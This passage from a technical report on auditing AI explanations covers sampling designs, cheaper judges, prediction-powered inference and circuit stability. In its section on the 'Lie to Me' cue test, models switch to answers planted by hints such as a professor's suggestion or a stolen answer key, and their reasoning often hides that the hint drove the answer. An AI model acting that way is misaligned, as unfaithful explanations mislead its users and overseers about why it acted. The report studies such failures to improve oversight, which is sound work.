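Predictors given explanations were wrong about Qwen3-32B in 18.6% of cases. Randomness accounts for 6.4 of those percentage points, about a third of the errors. For Gemma 3 27B, it accounts for 2.6 of 18.9 points, about a seventh. Better forecasts could have avoided most of the errors, so randomness can't be the main reason for these two models' low NSG.

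The ceiling excuses errors caused by randomness, but an explanation could have reported that randomness. If a model answers "yes" for a patient 60% of the time, its explanation could state that the case is close. Mayne and colleagues argue that a perfectly faithful model would do this, but they never saw a model do it. By that standard, some of the errors they attribute to randomness are also failures of explanation.

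The calculation leaves out variation in the explanations, because each model explained each original answer only once. Another run might have produced an explanation that helped the predictors more, or less. An auditor could measure this variation by collecting several explanations for the same answer and scoring each one.

An auditor who calculates such a ceiling should also find the most common answer in one set of runs and measure how often it occurs in another. Using the same runs for both steps makes the model look more predictable than it is and sets the ceiling too high. For example, if a model answers "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, the more common answer in a batch of ten runs will make up 62% of that batch on average.

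## Which prompts should be checked?

Suppose a clinic has logged 40,000 questions that patients asked its assistant, and an auditor can check only 4,000 of them. The log is the pool, the set of prompts to choose from. The auditor can draw from it at random, draw separately from different kinds of question, favour questions that look informative, or search for odd behaviour and investigate whatever turns up. The first three methods can estimate the mismatch rate of the whole pool, but the fourth can't do so alone.

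### Simple random sampling

In a simple random sample, every prompt has the same chance of selection. The sample's mismatch rate is an unbiased estimate, which means its average over all possible samples equals the pool's true rate. The auditor doesn't need to know where the failures are, and can use the same sample to answer later questions, such as whether explanations of long answers fail more often.

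The drawback is that most of the checks go to common prompts. If a tenth of the questions concern drug interactions, only about 400 of the 4,000 checks will cover them, however dangerous a misleading explanation of those answers might be.

### Stratified sampling

A stratified sample divides the pool into groups, or strata, using something the auditor knows before the check, such as topic or length. The auditor draws a random sample from each group and calculates

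estimated rate = sum over groups of (share of the pool × mismatch rate in the group's sample)

Suppose the explanations fail on 60% of the drug-interaction questions and 5% of the others. The overall rate is 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 5% = 10.5%. The variance of the estimate is a per-prompt variance divided by the number of checks, and the per-prompt variance depends on the design:

- With random sampling, it is 0.105 × 0.895 = 0.094.
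- Proportional allocation gives each group its share of the checks, here 400 and 3,600. The variance is the average of the variances within the groups, 0.1 × 0.24 + 0.9 × 0.0475 = 0.067. It is lower because a sample can no longer include too many drug questions by chance.
- Optimal allocation, or Neyman allocation, gives each group checks in proportion to its size times its standard deviation. The standard deviations are 0.490 and 0.218, so the drug questions get a fifth of the checks. The variance is (0.1 × 0.490 + 0.9 × 0.218)² = 0.060.

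| Design | Checks on drug questions | Variance per prompt | Margin with 4,000 checks, in points | Checks needed to match 4,000 random ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | about 400 | 0.094 | 0.95 | 4,000 |
| Proportional | 400 | 0.067 | 0.80 | 2,840 |
| Optimal | 800 | 0.060 | 0.76 | 2,560 |

The gain is modest, even though one group fails twelve times as often as the other. Most of it comes from proportional allocation, which doesn't require knowing the failure rates. Trying to improve on proportional allocation can increase the variance. If the auditor used 80% of the checks on drug questions, the variance would rise to 0.195, twice that of random sampling.

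Optimal allocation also needs standard deviations that nobody knows in advance. *ReLE* (2026), which describes a system for testing Chinese language models, estimates them from a pilot on 5% of each group. It then allocates the remaining checks in proportion to

share of the pool × standard deviation / √(cost per check)

If checking a drug question costs four times as much as checking any other, drug questions' share of the checks falls from 20% to 11%. *TS-Neyman* (2026) updates the allocation after every observation. It draws a plausible variance for each group from the evidence so far, then samples from the group where one more observation would help most if those variances were correct. It therefore keeps sampling groups whose variance is still uncertain.

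A pilot can miss rare failures. If 1% of a group's prompts produce mismatches, a pilot of 100 prompts has a 37% chance of finding none. If it finds none, the estimated standard deviation is zero, and the formula assigns the group no further checks. Setting a minimum number of checks per group avoids this.

Tests on real data also show modest gains. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a small model answer each exam question ten times and grouped the questions by how much its answers varied in meaning. They used the same answers to decide how many questions to draw from each group when testing a larger model. On a set of 3,000 academic questions, proportional allocation reduced the mean squared error to 91.4% of the error from random sampling, and their method reduced it to 83.7%. Knowing the true standard deviations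 would have given 82.8%. Across four test sets, the method needed 15% to 28% fewer labelled answers than random sampling for the same precision.

*A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) tested an image classifier on many datasets and found that Neyman allocation beat proportional allocation on only one of them. Proportional allocation is therefore a sensible default.

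Unequal allocation helps much more when failures are rare and concentrated. Suppose 1% of prompts have a mismatch rate of 20% and the rest have 0.02%. Compared with simple random sampling, proportional allocation reduces the variance by only 18%, but optimal allocation reduces it by 85%, so it needs about a seventh as many checks for the same precision. The auditor would still find fewer than one mismatch, on average, in about 3,100 checks on the low-risk prompts, so the estimate for that group would remain rough.

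### Giving each prompt its own weight

Under the optimal allocation in the clinic example, the auditor expects 480 mismatches in the 800 drug-interaction questions and 160 in the other 3,200. That makes 640 in 4,000 checks, or 16%, while the true rate is 10.5%. The 16% is too high because drug-interaction questions make up a fifth of the sample, a larger share than in the clinic's pool.

Inverse-probability weighting corrects this by letting each checked prompt stand for the number of prompts it represents. The auditor selected 800 of 4,000 drug questions, so each had a selection probability of 0.2 and counts as 1/0.2 = 5 questions. Each of the others had a probability of 3,200/36,000 and counts as 11.25. The estimate is then

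(480 × 5 + 160 × 11.25) / 40,000 = 10.5%

The same correction works if every prompt has its own selection probability. If the auditor draws n prompts from a pool of N, with probability q for a given prompt on each draw, the estimate is

estimated rate = (1/n) × sum of verdict / (N × q)

where a mismatch counts as 1 and any other verdict as 0. This simple version lets the same prompt come up twice. The estimate is unbiased if every prompt has some chance of selection, but a poor choice of probabilities can make it very noisy.

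For yes-or-no verdicts, choosing prompts in proportion to the square root of their expected chance of a mismatch can lower the variance compared with random sampling. In the clinic example, this would send 28% of the checks to drug questions and lower the per-prompt variance from 0.094 to 0.067. Choosing in proportion to the chance itself gains nothing over random sampling for such verdicts. In the example, it would send 57% of the checks to drug questions and leave the variance at 0.094. In *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026) recommend a rule that simplifies to the square root when verdicts are yes or no. Their method also uses predictions that take little compute to lower the variance further, though they tested it on numerical tables and images, not on language models.

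The greatest danger is a mismatch on a prompt that seemed safe. If the prompt's chance of being selected was a hundredth of what it would have been under random sampling, it gets a weight of 100. In a sample of 400, that one mismatch would raise the estimated mismatch rate by 25 percentage points. The usual safeguard is to draw some prompts at random. If a fifth of the draws are random, no weight can exceed 5.

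### Active testing on language models

Active testing uses a second model, the surrogate, to predict which test items are worth labelling. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) made this practical for large models by reducing the computation it needs. They put a few labelled examples into the surrogate's prompt instead of training it, and ran it once on each item in the pool. They were more likely to select items on which the surrogate's predictions disagreed with the target model's.

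The weights come from an estimator called LURE (levelled unbiased risk estimator), which allows for the fact that each item can come up only once. For the m-th of M draws, the weight is

v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1) × q) − 1)

where q is the item's selection probability on that draw. The estimate is the average of each item's score times its weight. With a pool of 40,000 and 400 draws, an item that was three times as likely to come first as under random sampling gets a weight of 0.34, while one that was half as likely gets 1.99. If the auditor checks the entire pool, every weight is 1 and the estimate is exact.

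Berrada and colleagues tested versions of Llama 2 with 7 and 70 billion parameters on four text-classification tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence contains hate speech. The median squared error was 32% lower than with random sampling, averaged over label budgets from 1 to 400. Random sampling would need roughly 47% more labels to reach the same error. The 7-billion-parameter model worked as a surrogate for the 70-billion-parameter model.

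The method also worked when it selected items using only the surrogate's uncertainty, without first running the target model on the whole pool. This can save money in an explanation audit, where the target model's answers can be the main expense. At 5.5 cents per answer with reasoning, running the target model on all 40,000 questions just to decide which to check would cost $2,200.

One test, on sentences from film reviews, went badly because the larger surrogate led the sampler to mislabelled items. Of the 45 items on which the target model had the highest losses, 75% were mislabelled. The problem disappeared after the researchers removed the 136 worst items. An explanation audit runs the same risk if the prompts that look most informative are also the ones the judge gets wrong.

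An auditor who runs active testing once also needs to know how far off the result may be. Berrada and colleagues estimated this by resampling the weighted scores. They report that their 95% intervals for the squared error contained the true value 88% of the time. With at least 100 labels, this rose to about 94% in most cases. The method has no theoretical guarantee, because each draw depends on the earlier ones.

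These results may not carry over to explanations. The scores were logarithmic losses, which become very large when a model is confidently wrong, so finding a few such items greatly improves the estimate. Finding particular items helps less when the score is a yes-or-no verdict. When Liu and colleagues adapted LURE to models that write whole answers, neither of their two versions beat random sampling. The surrogate was often confident about questions on which the target model was not, and the resulting large weights made the estimates unstable. They therefore switched to strata, where a bad guess about one question has little effect on the estimate.

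An auditor would also need a surrogate that predicts which prompts lead to failed explanations, and these may not be the prompts with hard questions. None of these experiments tested whether a surrogate can do this.

### Choosing what human raters see

Weighted sampling has saved far more in evaluating explanations for single neurons. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied image models, where an explanation might be that a neuron responds to lizards. The explanation's score is the correlation between the neuron's activation on each image and people's judgments of whether the image contains a lizard. The activations are easy to compute for all 50,000 images in a collection, but having three people label every image would cost about $600 for one explanation.

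Earlier studies reduced the cost by showing raters only the images that activated the neuron most. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, an earlier version of the work, that this ignores weaker activations and images that fit the explanation but don't activate the neuron. If a neuron responds only to dalmatians, the explanation "dogs" would look perfect, because all the top images contain dogs.

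A random sample avoids this bias but may miss the concept entirely. If 50 of the 50,000 images contain a lizard, a sample of 180 has an 84% chance of containing none. Model-guided importance sampling therefore uses SigLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, to guess where the concept appears. The procedure has three steps:

1. Multiply each image's activation by SigLIP's score for the concept, after expressing both relative to their averages. The larger the product, positive or negative, the higher the image's selection probability.
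2. Mix these probabilities with random sampling, which gets a weight of 20%.
3. Ask people about the selected images, and weight each one by its probability under random sampling divided by its actual selection probability.

This needed about 13 times fewer images than random sampling for the same accuracy.

The raters were wrong about 23% of the time, so for rare concepts, false sightings can outnumber real ones. Oikarinen and colleagues combined the ratings using Bayes' rule. They started with a prior probability that the concept is present, then multiplied the odds by 0.77/0.23, or about 3.3, for each yes and divided by the same number for each no. With a prior of 5%, three yeses out of three give a probability of 66%, and two out of three give 15%. A majority vote would count the concept as present in both cases.

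This reduced the number of ratings per image by a factor of about three. Together, the two methods lowered the cost of evaluating 1,000 explanations, with 180 images and three raters for each, from about $90,000 to $2,160. The best explanation method reached an average correlation of only about 0.2.

The methods were tested in a simulation with 23% rating errors and in a real trial. The trial covered ten neurons, with 600 images per neuron and nine raters per image. Its results were compared with the collection's existing labels, which also contain some errors.

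How much guided sampling helps depends on how well the guide recognises the concept. Oikarinen and colleagues grouped 2,048 neurons by how well SigLIP, the guide, recognised their concepts. With 180 images, guided sampling reduced the average relative error from 68% to 9% for the neurons whose concepts SigLIP recognised almost perfectly, about half of the total. For neurons where SigLIP did little better than guessing, the error was 27% with or without guided sampling.

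With 100 to 1,000 ratings per neuron, using SigLIP's estimate as the prior gave the best results, though the final score then partly depends on that estimate. With more than 1,000 ratings, giving every image the same prior worked better.

The saving is so large because the concepts are rare and a model that takes little compute can usually predict where they occur. An explanation audit could save as much on rare failures if they were equally predictable. At a mismatch rate of 30%, even a good predictor would help much less.

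### Screening for odd behaviour

Some auditors search a large pool for strange responses and investigate only those, as CHIVE does. This is a good way to find failures, and one confirmed case is enough to show that a failure exists. The cases can also help a developer fix the model. But they don't show how common the failure is, because the auditor chose prompts that looked suspicious. Prompts picked by hand for a notebook have the same limitation.

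Suppose a screen flags 200 of the clinic's 40,000 questions, and 120 of those turn out to be mismatches. The 60% mismatch rate applies only to the flagged questions. Across all 40,000, the auditor knows only that there are at least 120 mismatches, a rate of 0.3% or more.

A small random sample of the other 39,800 questions fills the gap. The auditor treats flagged and unflagged questions as two strata:

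estimated rate = flagged share × rate among flagged + unflagged share × rate among unflagged

If 400 random unflagged questions contain 20 mismatches, the estimated overall mismatch rate is 0.005 × 60% + 0.995 × 5% = 5.3%, with an interval from about 3.5% to 7.9%. The pool would contain about 2,100 mismatches, and the screen would have caught 6% of them. If the 400 questions contained no mismatches, the overall rate would probably be no higher than about 1%. At 11.4 cents per check, this extra sample costs about $46. The same judge should assess both groups, preferably without knowing which questions the screen flagged.

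Screening can also exaggerate how often a behaviour occurs on the flagged prompts. Suppose the model shows a behaviour in 10% of runs on every question. If the auditor runs each question five times and keeps those that show the behaviour at least three times, about 340 of the 40,000 will pass by chance. Each of these will have shown the behaviour in at least 60% of its screening runs, but will show it in only about 10% of new runs. As with the ceiling on the NSG, the auditor can avoid this error by selecting prompts with one set of runs and measuring the rate with another.

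### What the prompts stand for

Liu and colleagues distinguish between a model's error rate on a fixed pool of questions and its rate in the wider population the pool was drawn from. One of their test sets has 198 science questions. Checking all of them would give the pool's rate exactly, but if that rate were 30%, the wider population's rate would still be uncertain by about 6 points either way. Stratified and active sampling reduce only the error in estimating the pool's rate.

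Benchmark items are convenient because they are public and usually have known answers, so different teams can compare models on the same prompts. But the mix of topics reflects what the benchmark's creators chose to include. If half of a medical benchmark concerned drug interactions, the mismatch rate in the example would be 32.5%, compared with 10.5% for the clinic's patients. The auditor can correct for this by weighting each topic's mismatch rate by the topic's share of real use, but this works only if explanations fail equally often on benchmark questions and patients' questions about the same topic. They may not, because exam questions tend to be complete and carefully worded, while patients may leave out their age or ask two things at once.

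Templates are well suited to counterfactual edits, but the overall rate depends on how many variants of each template the auditor generates, and that mix doesn't match any natural population. It makes more sense to report the rate for each template, or to state the mix used to calculate the average.

Logged prompts come closest to actual use, but the auditor still has to decide whether to sample questions or patients. If ten patients sent half of the 40,000 questions, about half of a random sample of questions will come from those ten. That is right for estimating what share of the assistant's explanations are wrong. To find out what a typical patient encounters, the auditor should draw patients at random and then one question from each.

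Logs also leave out people who gave up on the assistant, conversations that the clinic removed for privacy, and uses that haven't started yet. If the clinic opens the assistant to children next year, the auditor can't estimate the mismatch rate on their prompts from this year's log, however many prompts the auditor checks.

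## Can a cheaper judge or proxy do the scoring?

Judging 4,000 prompts takes a person about 67 hours. A model can do it for $16 at the earlier prices, and a program that searches for key phrases can do it for free. But changing the judge can move the mismatch rate by more than 10 percentage points, far more than the sampling error with 4,000 prompts.

### Three judges, one set of answers

Young compared three judges on data from *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), a cue test of 12 models with downloadable weights. The test used 498 multiple-choice exam questions and several kinds of hint. A "sycophancy" hint attributed a wrong option to a Stanford professor, and a "consistency" hint claimed that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. "Metadata" hints put the option in a tag marked as the answer key, "grader" hints said that an automated grader expected it, and "unethical" hints said that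 it came from a stolen answer key. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the hinted option, and all three judges assessed the reasoning in every one of them:

- A pattern search looked for 38 kinds of phrase, such as "the professor suggested". Any match counted as an acknowledgment.
- A pipeline ran the same search, then passed the texts without a match to a panel of three language models. The panel decided by majority whether the answer depended on the hint, so a passing mention was not enough.
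- Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, answered the panel's question for every text.

The pattern search rated 74.4% of the cases faithful, the pipeline 82.6% and Sonnet 69.7%, so the mismatch rate ranges from 17.4% to 30.3% depending on the judge. For individual models, the pipeline and Sonnet differed by up to 30.6 percentage points, and the difference also depended heavily on the hint.

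| Hint | Cases | Faithful, pipeline | Faithful, Sonnet | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% | 0.06 |
| Consistency | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% | 0.11 |
| Metadata | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% | 0.36 |
| Grader | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% | 0.42 |
| Unethical | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% | 0.35 |

Cohen's kappa measures how far two judges agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

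On sycophancy hints, the pipeline and Sonnet agreed in 56.5% of cases. If they had labeled cases "faithful" at random, at their respective rates of 97.3% and 53.9%, they would have agreed in 53.7% of cases, so kappa is only 0.06.

In nearly all of those disagreements, the pipeline accepted a text that Sonnet rejected. Among the sycophancy cases, the pipeline alone accepted 883 and Sonnet alone accepted 2. In a typical disputed text, the model mentions the professor's choice, works through the problem and says it reached the same answer independently. Young considers both verdicts defensible, because the pipeline checks whether the text mentions the hint, while Sonnet checks whether the text gives it as a reason for the answer. Sonnet's reading seems better for an explanation audit, because a text that presents the hint as irrelevant misleads the reader unless the model switched its answer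 by chance.

Sonnet was not always the stricter judge. In one text that the pattern search had not flagged, it accepted a mention of the answer "most consistent with the expected format" as an indirect reference to a metadata hint, which seems generous. Young had no human labels, so the study can't show which judge was right more often.

Some of the differences may come from the set-up. The panel saw only the first 4,000 characters of a text, or roughly 1,000 tokens, so it would have missed an acknowledgment near the end of a long one. The pattern search's results are also inconsistent, since its rates for the five hints average about 82%, not 74.4%. The counts for the pipeline and Sonnet are consistent, so the comparison between those two is more reliable.

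The pipeline and Sonnet only partly agreed on how the 12 models ranked. Qwen3.5-27B came first under the pipeline and seventh under Sonnet, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. The rank correlation was 0.67, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.90. The rankings were stable only near the top and bottom, although *Lie to Me* describes them as stable across the two judges. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale came first or second under both, and Seed-1.6-Flash came last under both.

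Language models also have biases unrelated to definitions. *AURA* (Zhang, Hung and colleagues, 2026) lists several from earlier research: judges can respond to the order, length and formatting of the answers, and can favour their own output. The heart-disease example used the target model as its own judge, which is convenient but risks this last bias.

### More prompts make the wrong answer more precise

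Two numbers describe a judge's errors. Sensitivity is the share of true mismatches that the judge reports, and specificity is the share of true matches that it leaves alone. Suppose the true mismatch rate is 30%, and a judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85. It will report

0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.15 = 37.5%

In every 100 prompts, the cheaper judge misses 3 of the 30 mismatches and raises 10.5 false alarms, so it reports a mismatch rate of 37.5% when the true rate is 30%. With 40 prompts and 15 reported mismatches, the Wilson interval runs from 24% to 53%, which still contains the true rate. With 4,000 prompts, it runs from 36.0% to 39.0%, which excludes it. The true rate typically falls outside the interval at about 145 prompts, and adding more prompts after that only narrows the interval around the wrong rate.

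Comparisons between models are more reliable than the individual rates if the judge has the same error rates on both models. With the judge in the example, true rates of 30% and 25% become 37.5% and 33.75%, so the gap shrinks by a quarter but the order stays the same. Auditors can't assume that the error rates will match. In Young's data, the pipeline scored Qwen3.5-27B 30.6 points higher than Sonnet did and OLMo-3.1-32B 9.1 points lower, so at least one of the judges treated the two models differently.

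Young recommends running at least two judges and reporting the range. This is affordable, since Sonnet's 10,276 verdicts cost $48.99. The range shows how much the result depends on the choice of judge, but the true rate can lie outside it if both judges err in the same direction. Checking for this requires labels from a method the auditor trusts on some of the cases, which usually means paying people to label them.

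### Correcting for the judge's error rates

If the auditor knows a judge's error rates, simple algebra recovers the true rate. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, apply this correction, which epidemiologists have long used for imperfect medical tests, to language-model judges. For mismatches it becomes

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

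where the false-alarm rate is 1 minus the specificity. In the example that is (0.375 − 0.15) / (0.90 − 0.15) = 30%.

In practice the auditor has to estimate the error rates too. Suppose people label 400 of the 4,000 prompts, chosen at random. They find 120 mismatches, of which the judge reported 108, and 280 matches, of which the judge wrongly flagged 42. These counts give the error rates in the example, but with some uncertainty, and that uncertainty carries over into the result. Choi and colleagues give the approximate variance:

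variance = [q(1 − q)/M + p²s(1 − s)/n₁ + (1 − p)²f(1 − f)/n₀] / (s − f)²

Here q is the reported rate, M the number of judge verdicts, p the true rate, s the sensitivity, f the false-alarm rate, and n₁ and n₀ the numbers of labelled mismatches and matches. The corrected margin of error is 4.9 percentage points, while the 400 human labels alone would give 4.5. Unlimited judge verdicts would reduce the corrected margin to only about 4.5 points, because more verdicts shrink just the first term.

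A judge that is right in 86.5% of cases thus adds nothing, because false alarms and misses bring the two reported rates closer together. Dividing by the small difference between them (s − f) then magnifies every other error.

Choi and colleagues tested how often the correction reduces the number of human labels needed. Eight models answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and each judged the answers of the other seven. The researchers compared how many human labels the corrected estimate would need, assuming unlimited free verdicts from the judge, with how many direct labelling would need. The judge saved labels in only 6 of the 56 pairs of judge and answering model. On MMMU-Pro, where the questions include images, it never saved any.

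A judge's overall accuracy didn't reliably show how useful it was. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, yet using it would have required four times as many human labels as using no judge. GPT-5.5 answers about 80.5% of these questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would be right nearly as often as Claude Sonnet 5. The best pair was GPT-5.5 judging Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model. GPT-5.5 judged 89% of Llama's answers correctly and reduced the number of human labels needed by about 31%.

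The verdicts also cost money, so the six successful pairs would yield savings only if a human label cost more than $0.09, $0.34, $0.75, $0.80, $4.33 or $21.55, respectively. At $0.50 per label, two of them would. These figures come from judging exam answers, and deciding whether a text acknowledges a hint may be easier. The results are also specific to this correction, which uses the human labels inefficiently.

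### Prediction-powered inference

The waste is easy to see in the example. People found that 120 of 400 random prompts were mismatches, which is already an estimate of the mismatch rate, but the correction used their labels only to measure the judge's errors. Prediction-powered inference keeps that information. It starts with the judge's rate on all prompts and adds the average difference between human and judge on the random subset:

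estimated rate = judge's rate on all prompts + (human rate − judge's rate) on the subset

The judge flags 1,500 mismatches in 4,000 prompts, or 37.5%. On the 400 labelled prompts, it flags 150 and people find 120, so its rate is 7.5 percentage points higher than theirs. Subtracting that difference from 37.5% gives an estimate of 30%.

The estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, because the subset measures the judge's average error directly. A good judge makes the estimate more precise, since the differences between human and judge labels then vary less than the human labels do. The margin here is 3.6 points, compared with 4.5 for the 400 labels alone and 4.9 for the correction. Matching the 3.6-point margin without the judge would take about 610 human labels. The extra 210 would cost $105 at 50 cents each, while the judge's 4,000 verdicts cost $16.

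A judge that is wrong too often makes the estimate worse than one based on the human labels alone. Multiplying the judge's verdicts by a weight in both places they appear in the formula guards against this. The best weight is close to 1 for an excellent judge and 0 for a useless one. In the example, it is about 0.67 and reduces the margin to 3.3 points. An auditor with few human labels can't estimate the best weight well.

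### When to buy the expensive label

With a fixed budget, every human label leaves less money for additional prompts. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, worked out the best balance for prediction-powered inference. For yes-or-no verdicts, the share of prompts that should get a human label is

best share = √[(c/h) × E/(V − E)]

where h is the price of a human label, c is the price of everything else a prompt needs, E is the share of cases in which the judge is wrong, and V is p(1 − p), the variance of the human verdicts. The formula applies as long as E is less than V × h/(h + c). If the judge is wrong more often than that, people should label everything.

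Angelopoulos and colleagues include only the cost of the judge's verdict in c. In an explanation audit, each new prompt also needs answers from the target model, so c is $0.014 with short answers and $0.114 with 5,000 tokens of reasoning per answer. The table uses those prices, a cost of $0.50 per human label and a mismatch rate of 30%. The savings are relative to an equally precise audit in which people judge every prompt and there are no judge-model costs.

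| Judge's error rate | Best share, short answers | Saving | Best share, with reasoning | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9% | 61% | 27% | 33% |
| 10% | 16% | 35% | 46% | 12% |
| 13.5% | 22% | 20% | 64% | 3% |
| 20% | 75% | none | 100% | none |

Judges help less when answers are expensive, because their benefit comes from spreading the audit over many more prompts. They also help less when mismatches are rare. With short answers and a mismatch rate of 5%, a judge is worth using only if it is wrong in fewer than about 4.6% of cases, which is slightly better than the 5% error rate of a judge that never reports a mismatch.

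Researchers can also have people label more of the prompts that the judge is most likely to get wrong. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that a prompt's chance of getting a human label should be proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error, up to a threshold above which people label every case. If the judge's probabilities are well calibrated, a case it rates at 50% should go to a person about 2.3 times as often as one it rates at 95%. The estimate then divides each difference between the human label and the judge's score by that prompt's chance of selection, as in the inverse-probability weighting described earlier.

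They tested this by estimating how often people using Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing models, would get a better answer from GPT-4 than from Claude 2.1. A small Gemma model served as the cheap judge, and a majority vote over 10 verdicts by Gemini 1.5 Flash served as the expensive one. For a typical error of 5 percentage points, the method needed about 40% of the budget that the expensive judge alone would have needed. That was when the researchers could set the policy using comparisons between other models, and the gain was smaller when they had to learn it from 200 fully labelled cases.

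A further test used real human labels, which recorded whether a system's answers were correct and supported by a document. Mixing cheap and expensive labels helped here too, but choosing the uncertain cases for expensive labeling did little better than choosing at random. The cheap judge's stated uncertainty predicted its errors poorly. A random subset is also simpler, so it is a sensible default.

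### What the trusted labels have to be

Both repairs assume that the labelled prompts represent the rest. Zhang and colleagues warn that the "trusted" cases can inherit the judge's bias if the judge under audit, or a rule of thumb, picks them. Labelling only the cases where two judges disagree has a similar flaw, because it misses the errors they share. An auditor who wants more labels on disputed cases still needs to give the agreed ones some chance of selection.

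Error rates measured on one kind of prompt may not hold on another. If we treat Sonnet's verdicts as correct, Young's pipeline catches 67% of the mismatches on metadata hints but only 6% on sycophancy hints. An auditor who calibrated it on metadata hints and applied the correction to sycophancy hints would get a badly wrong mismatch rate. Drawing the labelled prompts from the audit itself avoids this problem for the overall rate, but estimating a separate rate for each kind of hint requires enough labelled prompts of that kind.

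Neither method determines what should count as a faithful explanation. If the human raters count any mention of the hint as faithful, prediction-powered inference will accurately estimate how often models fail to mention it, even if the auditor wanted to know whether they present it as a reason. Having two people label a few dozen difficult cases and discuss their disagreements would expose this mismatch before anyone pays for 400 labels.

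### Explanations computed on a cheaper model

A self-explanation has to come from the target model, but an explanation built from altered copies of a prompt doesn't. Liu and colleagues, whose estimates of LIME's cost appeared earlier, found that explanations computed on a small model often describe a large one nearly as well. They measure an explanation's fidelity as the share of altered prompts on which its simple formula predicts the large model's answer. Their procedure has two steps:

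1. For each task, compute explanations with both models on up to 50 prompts, and test whether those from the small model achieve at least 90% of the fidelity of those from the large one.
2. If they do, run both models once on every further prompt. Where the answers agree, use the small model's explanation. Where they differ, pay for one from the large model.

The explanations that passed kept over 90% of the fidelity, and Liu and colleagues report that costs fell by 88.2%. For GPT-4o, the average cost of LIME fell by a factor of 8.7 on judging film-review sentences but only 3.4 on MMLU. Harder questions probably produce more disagreements between the models, and the auditor has to go back to the expensive model for each one.

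The test in step 1 recalculates an ordinary interval after every prompt and stops when the result looks conclusive, which raises the risk of a false result, as described earlier. In practice, on average, 98.9% of the small models that passed still met the 90% standard, and the few that didn't were close to it.

The small model's explanations were slightly less useful than GPT-4o's own when Liu and colleagues used them to edit GPT-4o's prompts. They removed the least important worked examples for as long as GPT-4o's performance stayed above 90% of the original. On chemistry questions, they could remove 41% of the examples using the small model's explanations, 49% using GPT-4o's own, and 29% choosing at random. The gap was smaller when they removed deliberately harmful examples from film-review prompts. GPT-4o's accuracy recovered to 94.0% with the small model's explanations and 94.2% with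 its own.

Liu and colleagues expect small and large models to diverge on complex reasoning, where frequent disagreements would use up the savings. Even when the models agree on an answer, their reasons may differ. One model may say that a patient has heart disease because of his age and another because of his cholesterol, and comparing only their answers won't reveal the difference. The screening in step 1 gives assurance only about the average, so an auditor should test each borrowed explanation on the target itself. That takes a few answers instead of the 1,000 needed to build the explanation, so most of the saving remains.

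### Predicting the result of an edit

A model could also predict how an edit to the prompt would change the target's answers, so that the target doesn't have to be run. Running the original and edited prompts 30 times each, at half a cent per run, costs $0.30, while a prediction costs less than a cent. The predictor could be trained on the CHIVE investigations by Karvonen and colleagues, which provide thousands of edits with measured effects.

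The CHIVE team trained two models, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, to predict whether a given edit would change a given behaviour. Both improved on new conversations, on transcripts from a different source and on questions about planted hints, although the training data had not targeted hints. On the transcripts, they did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did just by reading them.

Training the models to explain the causes of their behaviour in their own words transferred much less. On planted hints, only the larger model improved notably, from a score of 0.59 to 0.68. When other models used these explanations to predict the effects of edits, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones.

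The predictors don't seem to rely on special access to their own workings. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on Qwen3-8B's behaviour, predicted that behaviour as well as Qwen3-8B did, and the same was true with the roles reversed. An auditor who wants to save money can therefore use any model that can learn the patterns. The result also means that a correct prediction isn't evidence that the target understands itself.

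*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) sets a harder task, in which an observer model predicts how often a behaviour will occur after an edit. The data came from running CHIVE on 4,000 real prompts with Qwen3.6-27B as the target. Quality filters left 4,520 training questions from 584 prompts and 200 test questions from another 72. No prompt appears in both sets, so the observer can't succeed on the test by remembering prompts from training.

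How the researchers built the data limits what a good score would mean. Only about 16% of the original prompts contributed questions, all of them about behaviour that Claude Opus found unexpected, so accuracy on ordinary prompts could be different. Many of the edits were included because their effect was either large (at least 50 percentage points) or close to zero (at most 10), and intermediate effects are probably harder to predict. Each rate is also estimated from 10 responses. If the true rate is 50%, the measured rate will typically be off by about 16 points, so even a perfect observer would appear to make errors of that size.

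Predictions need the same correction as a judge's verdicts, except that the trusted labels come from running the edits instead of from people. Suppose half of all edits change the behaviour, and each prediction costs $0.009, including the cost of generating one answer for the predictor to read. The formula of Angelopoulos and colleagues then gives a saving of about 5% of the cost of running every edit for a predictor that is right 80% of the time, and about 40% for one that is right 90% of the time.

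## Do circuits found on some prompts hold on others?

A researcher usually finds a circuit with one set of prompts and then uses it to explain how the model handles a whole task. If another set of prompts would have produced a different circuit, the explanation depends on the sample, and judging more cases won't change that. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) therefore treat a circuit as an estimate, like a mismatch rate, and measure how much it changes with the data.

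They used three standard tasks:

- Indirect object: after "Anna and Tom went to the shop. Tom gave a book to", the model should write "Anna".
- Verb agreement: the model should choose a singular or plural verb to match its subject.
- Greater-than: after "The war lasted from the year 1345 to the year 13", the model should write a number above 45.

The models were GPT-2 small, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, and a version of the Llama model trained to follow instructions.

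### From scores to a circuit

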